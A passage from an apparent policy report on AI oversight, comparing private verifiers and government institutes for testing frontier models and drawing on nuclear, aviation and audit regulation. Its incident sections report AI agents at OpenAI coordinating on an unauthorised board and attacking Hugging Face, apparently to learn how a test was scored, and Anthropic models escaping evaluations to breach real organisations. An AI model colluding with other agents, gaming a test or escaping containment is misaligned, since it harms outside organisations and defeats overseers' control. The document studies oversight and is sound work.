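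Fathom (2026) adds that a single public standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, would apply to both developers and verifiers. Verifiers could improve their methods without waiting for Congress, but lose their licences if their work did not "hold up in the field".

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. The FRONTIER Act would limit other ties between developers and verifiers but leave this arrangement in place. Competition improves a product when customers want a better one and can recognise it. Larkfield can easily compare verifiers on price, speed and how often they object to a release, and it may prefer the one that objects least. In Gujarat, competition pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing it. Short and colleagues also cite a study in which auditors became more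 lenient when they had more competitors.

The threat of losing a licence helps only if the government can recognise bad work in time. Suppose a careless verifier allows each of its two clients a 1 in 200 chance of causing a disaster each year, while a careful one would keep it to 1 in 1,000. The careless verifier still has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years without a disaster, and the careful one has about a 98 per cent chance. The government could learn very little from a clean record, so it would have to examine the verifier's work directly.

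Hadfield is probably right that the field needs more money and more teams working on new tests, but a government could also provide that money through grants or contracts. Compulsory fees may be steadier than grants, though a government can suspend a compulsory scheme too, as CMMC's assessors found.

Private verifiers would also be only partly protected from political pressure, because a government that grants licences can threaten to revoke them. They would be better protected than CAISI's staff if the law required the government to publish its reasons for revoking a licence and let verifiers appeal to a court.

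Much of the benefit of competition is available even if a public body, rather than the developer, chooses the assessor. Several private teams could compete for the public body's contracts, and it would judge them on whether they find problems that other teams miss.

### Which remedies work with three assessors?

If developers choose their assessors, the government can try to reduce what assessors gain from being lenient or increase what they can expect to lose by it. The table compares five ways of doing this for three assessors and six developers.

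| Remedy | Main cost | Effect with three assessors and six developers |
|---|---|---|
| A public body appoints the assessor | Expert staff to make the appointments; possible delay | Strong, because a developer can no longer dismiss a critical assessor |
| Pooled fees | A fund and someone to run it | Useful if payment is compulsory and the fund chooses the assessor |
| Rotation | A new team has to learn each developer's systems | Weak if developers choose the next firm |
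| Re-testing | Perhaps 10 to 20 extra assessments a year | Strong if government testers do it well |
| A ban on pay that depends on the verdict | Very little | Weak alone, because the assessor still wants to be rehired |

Appointment by a public body helps more when an assessor has few clients. Wexcombe no longer gains anything by softening its report on Larkfield, since Larkfield can't decide whether to keep it as assessor. The public body could also promise each competent assessor two developers a year, so that Wexcombe could write a harsh report without risking half its income. However, Wexcombe would depend on the officials who appoint it and might give them the answers they want. Random assignment would reduce the officials' influence, but there are only three firms, and if one has recently advised Larkfield, only two may be eligible.

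Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund that would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest each company contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million a year by their estimate. Together, six developers would contribute $60 million to $300 million a year. In the earlier model, a private market doing 48 assessments a year would cost $65 million to $77 million, near the bottom of that range.

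Under the proposal, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, would start the fund and an independent non-profit would run it. If payment were voluntary, a developer that disliked its reports could stop contributing. The fund would then lose about a sixth of its income, if contributions were equal, so its managers would have a reason to be cautious. A law making payment compulsory would largely solve this.

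Koivula and Tlaie also recommend rotating assessors after a set period, as the United Kingdom requires for listed companies' auditors. Wexcombe would then eventually lose Larkfield as a client, however lenient its reports were. With only three assessors, though, Larkfield would choose its next one from the other two, and a reputation for leniency would still help them get chosen. If a public body set the order and each term lasted three years, Wexcombe would return six years after leaving. Gujarat already limited each firm to three years at a plant, but many audits there were still false.

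Rotating staff between clients would be cheaper than changing firms and would address the familiarity that Short and colleagues describe. Wexcombe could keep its secure laboratory and its knowledge of Larkfield's systems while sending new people to judge the evidence.

Re-testing raises the chance that a lenient assessor will be exposed. With the invented figures above, leniency stops being profitable once that chance reaches 21 per cent. To reach it, the government would need to repeat about ten of 48 assessments a year if a second test always revealed a lenient report, or about 20 if it revealed only half of them. At the earlier model's extra cost of $1 million for each government assessment, re-testing would cost between $10 million and $20 million a year.

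Government testers are well placed to do this because, like Gujarat's engineering colleges, they don't compete for the private firms' work. They would need the same version of the model, with the same filters and tools. Even then, two careful teams could get different results, so one disagreement wouldn't prove that Wexcombe was lenient. Duflo and colleagues could look for bias across thousands of readings, but a government with 16 reports a year from each assessor would have to study the reasons for each disagreement.

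A ban on result-based pay at least stops Larkfield from withholding the fee after a critical report. Duflo and colleagues note that in 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required upfront payment. Gujarat's bonuses were compatible with a ban on result-based pay, because auditors earned them for matching the repeat measurements, not for reporting that a plant had passed or failed.

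### Letting an insurer choose the assessor

The AI Frontiers essay, which the Institute for Law & AI has republished, recommends compulsory liability insurance instead of IVOs, so that the company judging the risk loses money if it judges wrongly.

Suppose the law required Larkfield to carry $1 billion of cover. If an insurer believed that Larkfield had a 1 in 200 chance each year of causing that much damage, it would need an annual premium of at least $5 million. If the real chance were 1 in 100, the insurer's expected loss would be $10 million a year, so believing a lenient report would cost it an average of $5 million a year. The insurer would therefore have a reason to hire Wexcombe itself and ask for an accurate report. A large insurer could also afford to lose Larkfield as a customer, since it has thousands of others.

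Insurers can also have a broader interest in safety than their clients do. In a blog post, the Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fire insurance. A fireproof house also protects the houses next to it, but its owner gains nothing from protecting them. An insurer that covers most of the neighbourhood does, so it has more reason to invest in fire safety. An insurer that covered several AI developers might pay for safety research that no single developer would fund.

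Insurers may not want this business. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought US government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Those are ordinary business risks, and their cost can be spread across far more customers than six frontier developers. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base a premium on, and a flaw common to several models could produce claims from several developers at once.

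Three other proposals would replace or supplement ordinary insurance:

- Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government programme that charges developers a fee for each large training run. Its recommended fee would depend on effective compute, roughly the computing power used after allowing for better methods. This would be easier to calculate than a premium based on safety tests, but if nothing else affected the fee, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one.
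- Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that if developers shared liability for each other's disasters, they might set up a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have. Each would then have a reason to monitor the rest. Six developers are few enough to organise, but they would be reluctant to show rivals their secrets, and they would share an interest in keeping bad news from the public.
- AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require developers to issue catastrophe bonds. Investors would receive regular payments and lose their money if a defined disaster occurred, so they would want accurate assessments. The money would be set aside in advance, but the developer and its investors could end up arguing about whether an event met the definition.

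Private insurance also covers losses only up to a limit. If Larkfield's model caused $100 billion of damage, an insurer with a $1 billion policy would pay 1 per cent of it. The insurer would therefore care about accidents costing up to $1 billion but have no financial reason to pay for tests that distinguish a $1 billion disaster from a $100 billion one. A government that required insurance would still have to commission those tests.

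## What can government testers and private evaluators each do?

A government that commissions a test needs people who can carry it out, whether they are government staff or outsiders. In mid-2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. That summer, the private team that investigated the break-in at Hugging Face consisted of three researchers, who had six days on site.

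That comparison makes government look stronger than it is. The American institute has had a much worse year than the British one, and private evaluators have seen a good deal of what goes on inside the companies.

### The British and American institutes

UK AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, and it funds outside researchers with more than £15 million in grants. It tests leading models before and after release to see, among other things, whether they can help with cyberattacks, how well their safeguards hold, and whether they can evade attempts to control them. It publishes research and gives away many of its testing tools.

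The institute's access to models depends on agreements with companies, including one with Google DeepMind on joint research. In a 10 Downing Street press release, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

The government promised the institute another £120 million in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread over three years, that would raise the institute's yearly funding by about 60 per cent. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments*, the same government budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents where AI agents go rogue.

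In 2026, the AI Security Institute compared the hacking ability of closed models with that of open-weight models, which anyone can download. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays this small, a hacking skill that Larkfield restricts with filters could be available without them about half a year later.

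The other is a June preprint from the institute and Oxford, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). In it, AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Neither study obviously needed state secrets, and a well-funded private group could probably have done both. The institute's position inside government matters more for how its conclusions are used. In November its directors wrote to Burnham about the risk that AI systems would soon improve themselves without human involvement (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They warned that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns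 AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham repeated their conclusions to a parliamentary committee and called for an international agreement.

The institute published this letter because the Prime Minister asked it to, and a prime minister who disliked the warning might not have asked. CAISI, the American institute, has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders can't judge its recent work.

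### What only a government can readily bring

Governments know things about attackers that developers don't. Suppose an intelligence service has learned that a group tried to make a biological weapon and got stuck at one step. A government scientist can test whether Larkfield's model would have helped with that step. A private evaluator working from published research might not think to test for it.

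The question is then a secret, and if the scientist types it into a model running on Larkfield's servers, Larkfield's engineers may be able to read it. The government can ask some of those engineers to get security clearances, run the test in a sealed computing environment, or take a copy of the model to a secure government building. Each option needs Larkfield's agreement, so the government's cleared staff and secure buildings are less useful while access is voluntary. Most private evaluators still have neither. UK AISI's interim director in mid-2026 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

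While access is voluntary, the institutes also can't compel it. If Larkfield won't provide a version of its model with the refusals removed, UK AISI can test the public version, as any customer could, and complain to ministers. It can't search for undisclosed internal models or delay a release. Some bills would give a public body the power to compel access.

A government can sometimes get developers to cooperate without a law. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks American developers would let investigators in if the White House told them to, because OpenAI and Anthropic won't risk their stock market listings by suing. He calls this objectionable but doubts that Congress will act in time. This arrangement works only when the White House is interested, and a developer on good terms with the administration could avoid scrutiny.

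### How private evaluators work

METR, the non-profit that reviews Anthropic's risk reports, has one of the strictest payment policies. It doesn't accept compensation for its evaluations, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. METR therefore has no fee to lose by publishing a critical evaluation, but it still needs developers' goodwill because it can't evaluate an unreleased model without their permission.

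METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess whole companies instead of single models. METR tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February and March 2026, and published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). To find out whether AI agents working inside these companies could deliberately cause harm there, METR looked at what harmful actions the agents were capable of, why they might attempt them, and whether they would have the opportunity.

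The companies let METR test internal models, read the reasoning the models wrote before acting, and review non-public evidence. METR also surveyed 349 technical staff about how they used AI at work, then wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the public report. METR said it had left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

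Four rival companies therefore chose to show a private organisation some of their secrets, though no law required it. A company with something to hide could have declined to take part, and the public would have learned nothing about it from the study.

Other evaluators are more specialised. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions. SecureBio, another non-profit, assesses biological risks. Transluce examines how AI agents behave and how well developers' own tests capture that behaviour. Goodfire uses its own software to study the internal workings of models.

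Government testers and private evaluators also have different relationships with developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's current project at OpenAI looks much like contract work.

### Six days at OpenAI

On 26 August 2026, METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. It reported that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

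Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit did the assessment. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. They had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

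The parent company of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI, and the article is openly critical, but the investigators themselves described these weaknesses. They had deep access to the records but too little time to read them.

Three people working on site for six days do 18 days of work, or about 144 hours. That is less than a third of the time FedRAMP's staff spent on Microsoft's government cloud. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. OpenAI may dispute that number, but if it is right, giving every incident the same attention would take 1,440 days of work at one company, or a year's work for six to seven people.

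A government team with legal powers could have stayed until it finished. But it would have faced the same mass of records, and it would probably also have used AI agents to sort through them. Britain's new unit for rogue agents will need enough people to check the work of any AI agents it uses to sort records.

### Tests that reach real companies

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had got out of a test of their hacking ability. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models also got out of misconfigured evaluations and broke into real organisations. The incidents went back to April, and Anthropic disclosed them at the end of July.

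Testing whether a model can hack requires letting it try, often with its safeguards switched off. A mistake in setting up the test can then harm an uninvolved company. Developers, private evaluators and government institutes can all make that mistake, so a supervisor should examine how an assessor runs its tests as well as how it judges the results. For instance, a second team could check that the model can't reach the internet before a dangerous test begins. Someone should also watch the test and be able to stop it.

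Accreditation could include these checks, much as A2LA gives FedRAMP's penetration testers a practical exercise. A private firm that ignored them could lose its licence. A government institute doesn't need a licence, so someone outside it would have to inspect its tests and report to a minister or the legislature.

### What developers want from outside assessors

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, set out its members' approach in August 2025, a year before these incidents came to light. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three uses for outsiders.

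The first is confirmation. If Larkfield reports that its model falls just short of a dangerous score, an assessor can repeat the test or check whether the score supports Larkfield's conclusion. In the second, which the Forum calls robustness, the assessor uses its own methods to test the model, including attacks on the model's safeguards. In the third, supplementation, the assessor adds to the developer's own team, for example by designing a biology test that Larkfield's staff don't know how to write. Supplementation can make a model safer, but it gives the public little independent evidence.

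The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the information they need, with protection for training data and model weights. It expects developers to decide when to bring assessors in and how thorough the assessment should be. It says outside assessment complements internal safety work and doesn't replace it.

Minimum access makes sense when an assessor is confirming results, because everyone knows in advance what it has to repeat. An assessor looking for problems that nobody has noticed can't list in advance the files it will need. METR argued in October 2026 that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Larkfield has good reasons to protect its secrets, but the Forum's approach would also let it decide which of them were relevant to its own failures.

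The Forum acknowledges that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that people who understand both AI and a field such as biosecurity are rare. Without technical standards, assessors use different methods, so their results are hard to compare. The Forum wants accreditation, training and a sustainable way to pay for assessments, though it doesn't say who should pay.

### The September pledges

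On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same, with "employee-like access". Both companies are members of the Frontier Model Forum, which had recommended far less access as a minimum.

The negotiations were difficult. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, says both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared reports would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic later became more flexible. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a METR team had started work. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four evaluators.

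| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Whether models covertly undermine attempts to control them | OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or commercial reasons |
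| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and how well its monitoring works | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

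METR's terms at Anthropic are the closest to the original promise. Its team has company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may question those redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal the removed material.

Anthropic doesn't treat every evaluator this way. It has three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio is in the lowest, so it needs Anthropic's permission to publish its review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic can therefore block an outside report on one of the most serious risks, though it says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

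OpenAI's terms are tighter. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research stresses its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

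Suppose Larkfield had the same rule, and one of its engineers told an evaluator that a monitoring system had been off for a week. The evaluator could publish this if it found the gap in the logs. If the logs were missing and Larkfield refused to confirm the engineer's account, the evaluator could report only that Larkfield had declined to confirm something and how that limited the evaluator's conclusions. A careful reader might suspect a problem but wouldn't know that monitoring had been off.

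Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports further criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, its evaluators must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That rule could easily discourage someone from reporting a problem discreetly.

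OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more people. Lama Ahmad, a manager at OpenAI, said evaluators would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but he concludes, rightly on the published terms, that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise.

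Even METR's access at Anthropic excludes the model's architecture, which would help an evaluator judge whether the model could hide its reasoning. METR can report this gap, but it can't require Anthropic to show it more.

### Can governments hire the people they need?

Leicht says the US government "currently lacks the talent and expertise" to oversee frontier developers. He thinks private evaluators can hire faster and already work well with developers' staff. He expects that a developer's Slack channel would go quiet if NSA officials joined it.

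UK AISI is strong evidence that a government can hire such people. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and its technical staff include others from leading AI companies. It calls itself the world's largest and best-funded team of its kind in an August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, and few private evaluators are likely to have its £66 million a year. Staff from this background should also find it easier to talk to developers than Leicht's imagined team from the NSA would.

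Leicht's complaint about CAISI is mostly political. He calls its staff talented and committed, but thinks the administration doesn't fully trust the institute. Several departments also want to control AI policy, so expertise built in one could be wasted if another won control. Private evaluators can work for whichever department is in charge. This is a good reason for the American government to use them now, but it doesn't show that governments in general can't hire talented staff.

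Britain hasn't tested whether a government could hire enough people to assess every frontier developer continuously. Putting six evaluators inside each of six developers would take 36 people, about a third of UK AISI's technical staff in mid-2026. Those people would have to stop most of their other work, and six may be too few for one company. Stein and colleagues thought a public body in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff.

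Leicht also argues that putting officials inside private companies is too intrusive, and compares it with the Chinese Communist Party's presence in Chinese firms. A private team keeps some distance between the government and the company's daily work, but how much depends on the contract. If the team has to pass everything it sees to the White House, the company may not notice much difference from having officials there.

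### Could private evaluators replace government testers?

Josh Gottheimer argues for NSA reviews partly on the grounds that private evaluators lack capacity and clearances. Supporters of private evaluation partly agree with him about capacity. Leicht describes METR as the closest to being able to do the whole job, with Apollo some way behind and others doing narrower work. A government that relied on METR alone would have no one else to turn to if METR made a serious mistake.

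But private capacity is growing. In early 2026, a single tester spent about three weeks inside Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). METR and Apollo have now agreed to put 12 people inside Anthropic and OpenAI, a third of the 36 in the example above. Steady funding would let private evaluators hire more, though they would compete with government institutes for many of the same people.

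Private evaluators' lack of security clearances is easier to fix than Gottheimer suggests. Clearances are held mainly by individuals, so a government can clear an evaluator's staff if it is willing to wait several months. Leicht suggests turning some evaluators into federally funded research and development centres, which are private organisations that do research for the US government and can more easily handle national security work. Those evaluators would depend more on the government, and some developers might be less willing to share confidential information with them.

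Many assessments don't need clearances. METR could study how four companies' agents might cause harm, and investigate the Hugging Face attack, without classified information about foreign weapons programmes. At OpenAI it lacked time, which more clearances would not have given it.

Gottheimer's argument is stronger for tests that depend on secret intelligence, such as whether a model would help a particular group overcome a known obstacle to building a weapon. A cleared private team could run such a test, but government specialists would have to choose the questions and judge whether the answers mattered. Even Leicht accepts that the government will need some expertise of its own to oversee private evaluators.

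## How do other high-risk industries divide the work?

Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices have long had to decide which checks to do themselves. Stein and colleagues studied nine auditing regimes to find out when public bodies do more of the auditing, and whether the same conditions hold for advanced AI. Eight of the regimes are American and cover civil aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, the power grid and defence contractors. The ninth is the European Union's regime for large online platforms.

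### What the study measured

The paper scores each industry low, medium or high on seven factors. Most of these are hard to measure directly, so it uses a stand-in for each.

| Factor | Stand-in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the risk | Length of the relevant ISO standards, and the share still in draft | AI: high, because of 12 requests for new standards |
| Harm to outsiders | A related event in the UK's National Risk Register | Nuclear accident: high (catastrophic, though very unlikely) |
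| Cost of verification | How invasive the tests are | Aircraft: high, because tests take place in real use |
| Sensitivity of information | The strictest official classification | Company accounts: medium |
| Market concentration | The Herfindahl index | AI: high |
| Scarcity of skills | Salary for a comparable job | Telecoms engineer: low, at $108,000 |
| Public attention | Google News results, 2019–2024 | Radio devices: low, at 40,000 |

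The authors call the first four factors together "criticality". The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share, so a hundred firms of equal size would score 100. For AI, they assumed six developers, two with 25 per cent each and four with 12.5 per cent each. That gives 2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875, and they count anything above 1,000 as high.

They then scored low, medium and high as 1, 2 and 3 and averaged the scores. The table shows these averages alongside the regulator's role in the three steps of an audit: developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence.

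| Regime | Average score | Steps that involve the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | All three |
| Civil aircraft | 2.43 | All three, with outside help on evidence |
| Medical software | 2.29 | All three, with outside help on evidence |
| Large online platforms | 2.00 | All three, with more outside help on evidence |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.86 | Two |
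| Cybersecurity of the power grid | 1.86 | Developing standards only |
| Credit ratings | 1.50 | Developing standards only |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Developing standards only |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | Developing standards only |

Public bodies do more in industries with higher scores. The paper attributes this mainly to criticality and concentration, but those factors don't explain the middle of the table. Medical software, online platforms, defence contractors and the power grid all average exactly 2.0 across those five scores, yet regulators take part in every step for medical software and online platforms and only help develop standards for the power grid.

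Some of the stand-ins are also odd. Credit ratings score low for harm to outsiders because the nearest event in the risk register was a technical failure at a large retail bank. That score is hard to defend after the ratings failures that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. The authors acknowledge that their cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary and depend on which cases they chose.

A bigger limitation is that the paper assumes a regime works better when the auditor's strengths suit the industry's risks, but doesn't test this against accidents or frauds. If governments often choose badly, a rule based on their choices will repeat their mistakes. Nine cases are also too few to separate the effect of criticality from the effects of history or politics.

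The average for AI could be anywhere from 1.7, which is below the score for defence contractors, to 2.86, which is above the score for nuclear plants. A government therefore can't use the overall score to decide what to do about AI, and the paper's recommendations depend on looking at each kind of audit separately.

### The three-step rule

Stein and colleagues suggest that a government first ask how critical an audit is. If the risks are severe or poorly understood, the checks are expensive, or the information is secret, the auditor should be a public body or someone a public body appoints. Developers should choose their own auditors only where the risks are well understood and the tests are standard.

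The government should then ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work, or could acquire them efficiently. The need for many audits favours private firms, as long as the audits don't require sensitive information. Third, the government should pick the type of auditor that fits both answers.

For AI, the authors want public bodies to take part directly in tests of critical risks that need deep access to the model and involve sensitive information. They imagine a joint team of officials, publicly appointed experts and senior people from the developer. Private firms under public supervision could do governance audits, most security audits and standard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks.

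Some of Larkfield's checks are easy to assign under this rule. Government scientists or experts they appoint would test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. A private firm could check whether staff follow the release procedure.

It is harder to decide who should assess the security of the model's weights. Penetration testing is a mature trade, which favours private firms, but a report explaining how to steal the weights would be dangerous if it leaked. The rule has an exception for security audits with such findings, and at Larkfield that exception might cover the most important part of the audit. Safeguards pose a similar problem, because a tester needs only a customer's access to attack them but the findings are sensitive. The rule doesn't specify which consideration should take priority.

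The right division of work can also change over time. In several of the nine industries, public bodies learned from years of access to companies' information and wrote clearer guidelines, and private auditors later took over some of the work. The paper recommends that AI institutes do critical audits themselves, partly to learn how. On this view, a biology test that needs government scientists today could go to a private laboratory once everyone agrees on how to run it.

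### How many public staff?

One estimate of how many people a public body would need divides the number of public employees who work on audits in each industry by that industry's revenue, then multiplies the result by $25 billion, the size of the US generative AI industry in 2024. Aviation has 1,822 such employees and $63 billion of revenue, or 28.9 employees per billion dollars, which gives about 720 for AI.

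AI companies' sales have grown several times over since then. The last column below applies the same ratios to a $150 billion industry, a round figure for illustration.

| Regime | Public auditing staff | Staff per $1 billion | Authors' estimate for AI at $25 billion | Same ratio at $150 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 36 | 66.7 | 1,250–2,000 | 10,000 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | 28.9 | 600–900 | 4,340 |
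| Power grid cybersecurity | 11 | 13.6 | 250–400 | 2,040 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 6.5 | 100–200 | 980 |

The ratios for credit ratings, radio devices and company accounts give fewer than 30 staff at $25 billion. The estimate of hundreds of public auditors assumes that AI remains critical and concentrated, like the industries in the table.

The nuclear figure is the weakest. It is 36 people divided by the market for cybersecurity at nuclear plants, whereas the aviation figure uses the revenue of the aircraft industry itself. Dividing by the value of the electricity the plants sell would give a far smaller ratio. The estimate of $0.36 billion for the cybersecurity market also doesn't match the printed ratio, since 36 divided by 0.36 is 100. The staff counts are rough too, because they were often estimated by dividing an office's people equally among its tasks.

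Revenue is also a poor measure of how much auditing AI needs. Suppose Larkfield sells the same model to six times as many customers. Its revenue might rise sixfold, but testing whether the model can help make a pathogen takes as long as before. If a price war then halved Larkfield's revenue, the formula would halve the number of auditors, even though the model would be no safer. More customers can mean more harm when something goes wrong, and more revenue would let a levy on developers raise more. But with six developers, the work depends mostly on how many models they release and how thoroughly someone tests each one. The authors themselves warn that the size of the industry need not match the demand for audits.

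The paper's appendix has a better starting point. It reports how much work 11 people from AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits thought it would take to audit one new model or significant update. They estimated that within one to three years, if the risks proved high, a month of attacks on the model by outside experts would take 10 to 100 people. A month of deep tests for hidden abilities and tendencies would take another 10 to 100, and judging all the results would take 3 to 20. A governance audit would need only one to three people for two to eight weeks.

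If public staff did the expert attacks and deep tests and judged the results, each release would take 23 to 220 person-months. If six developers each had eight major releases a year, the work would take 1,104 to 10,560 person-months, or 92 to 880 full-time staff. Assessing only one release per developer each year would take 12 to 110 full-time staff.

"Hundreds" is therefore reasonable if every major release gets a full assessment, regardless of how much the industry earns. UK AISI's technical staff of just over 100 could manage yearly assessments, but they would have little time for research or other work.

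### Inspectors who work at the plant

The study's nuclear case covers only cybersecurity. Safety inspections at American reactors show more fully how a government can do its own checking.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two of its employees, called resident inspectors, at every nuclear power plant. On an ordinary day they might visit the control room, read the operators' logbook, and watch a test or repair of important equipment, according to the NRC. The company's staff run and maintain the plant, and the inspectors check that they meet federal safety requirements.

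Two people can't be experts in everything, so specialists visit from the NRC's regional offices to inspect subjects such as fire protection, security and radiation. The NRC's *Reactor Inspection Basics*, a page archived in 2012, says these specialists might make 10 to 25 routine inspections at each plant a year.

The government introduced resident inspectors gradually, starting in 1974 with a trial that placed two inspectors where they could cover four sites. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, the NRC had 20 residents in 1978 and expanded faster because of the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. By 1981 it had residents at every operating site. An early review, *Is It Working*, describes a plan for 174 residents, with one for each reactor in operation or testing and another to lead the work at each site. The NRC based these numbers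 on how many reactors and sites there were, not on the value of the electricity they sold.

Placing two resident assessors at each of six AI developers would take 12 people, the same number that METR and Apollo Research agreed to place inside Anthropic and OpenAI. A resident at Larkfield could notice if someone loosened a filter a week after the visiting assessors left, or if the company was using an undisclosed model internally. Specialists would still have to visit for the biological weapons test.

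This example doesn't fit the three-step rule very well. Much of the nuclear residents' work is routine checking of whether staff follow written requirements. Stein and colleagues would give routine governance audits of AI developers to private firms, since the methods are mature and the information is mostly not secret. But the US government uses its own employees for routine checks at reactors, perhaps because a small lapse there can lead to a disaster. A government that saw frontier AI in the same way might want officials to do the routine checks as well as those that involve secret information.

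Resident inspectors would have a harder job at an AI developer than at a nuclear plant. A reactor stays in one place, changes slowly and runs within agreed limits. Larkfield's staff work in several offices and change their software every week, and there are no agreed limits on how dangerous a model's answers may be. Anton Leicht also objects to putting officials inside private companies, but Americans have accepted this at nuclear plants for about 50 years.

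It is hard to say how much the residents improve safety. NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* says they have contributed directly to it, but every plant has them, so there is no comparison group. Inspectors who spend years at one site may also become too familiar with its managers, like the factory auditors who returned to the same suppliers.

Public inspection can also shrink. In 2026 the NRC kept two resident inspectors at each plant but made their regular inspections more targeted, and it made regional team inspections smaller and less frequent. It said plants' good performance justified a lighter burden and the changes would not weaken its oversight. That may be right, but a resident who takes over part of a specialist's inspection doesn't necessarily have the specialist's skills.

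### When Boeing's employees act for the regulator

Civil aircraft rank second in the study for public involvement. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the safety rules and decides whether a new design may fly. But it also lets manufacturers' employees approve parts of an aircraft as representatives of the government, under a 2005 policy called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA).

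Delegation makes sense because the people who designed a wing know more about it than a visiting official, and the FAA would need far more engineers to check every part itself. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, though, the delegates are a first party, not independent assessors.

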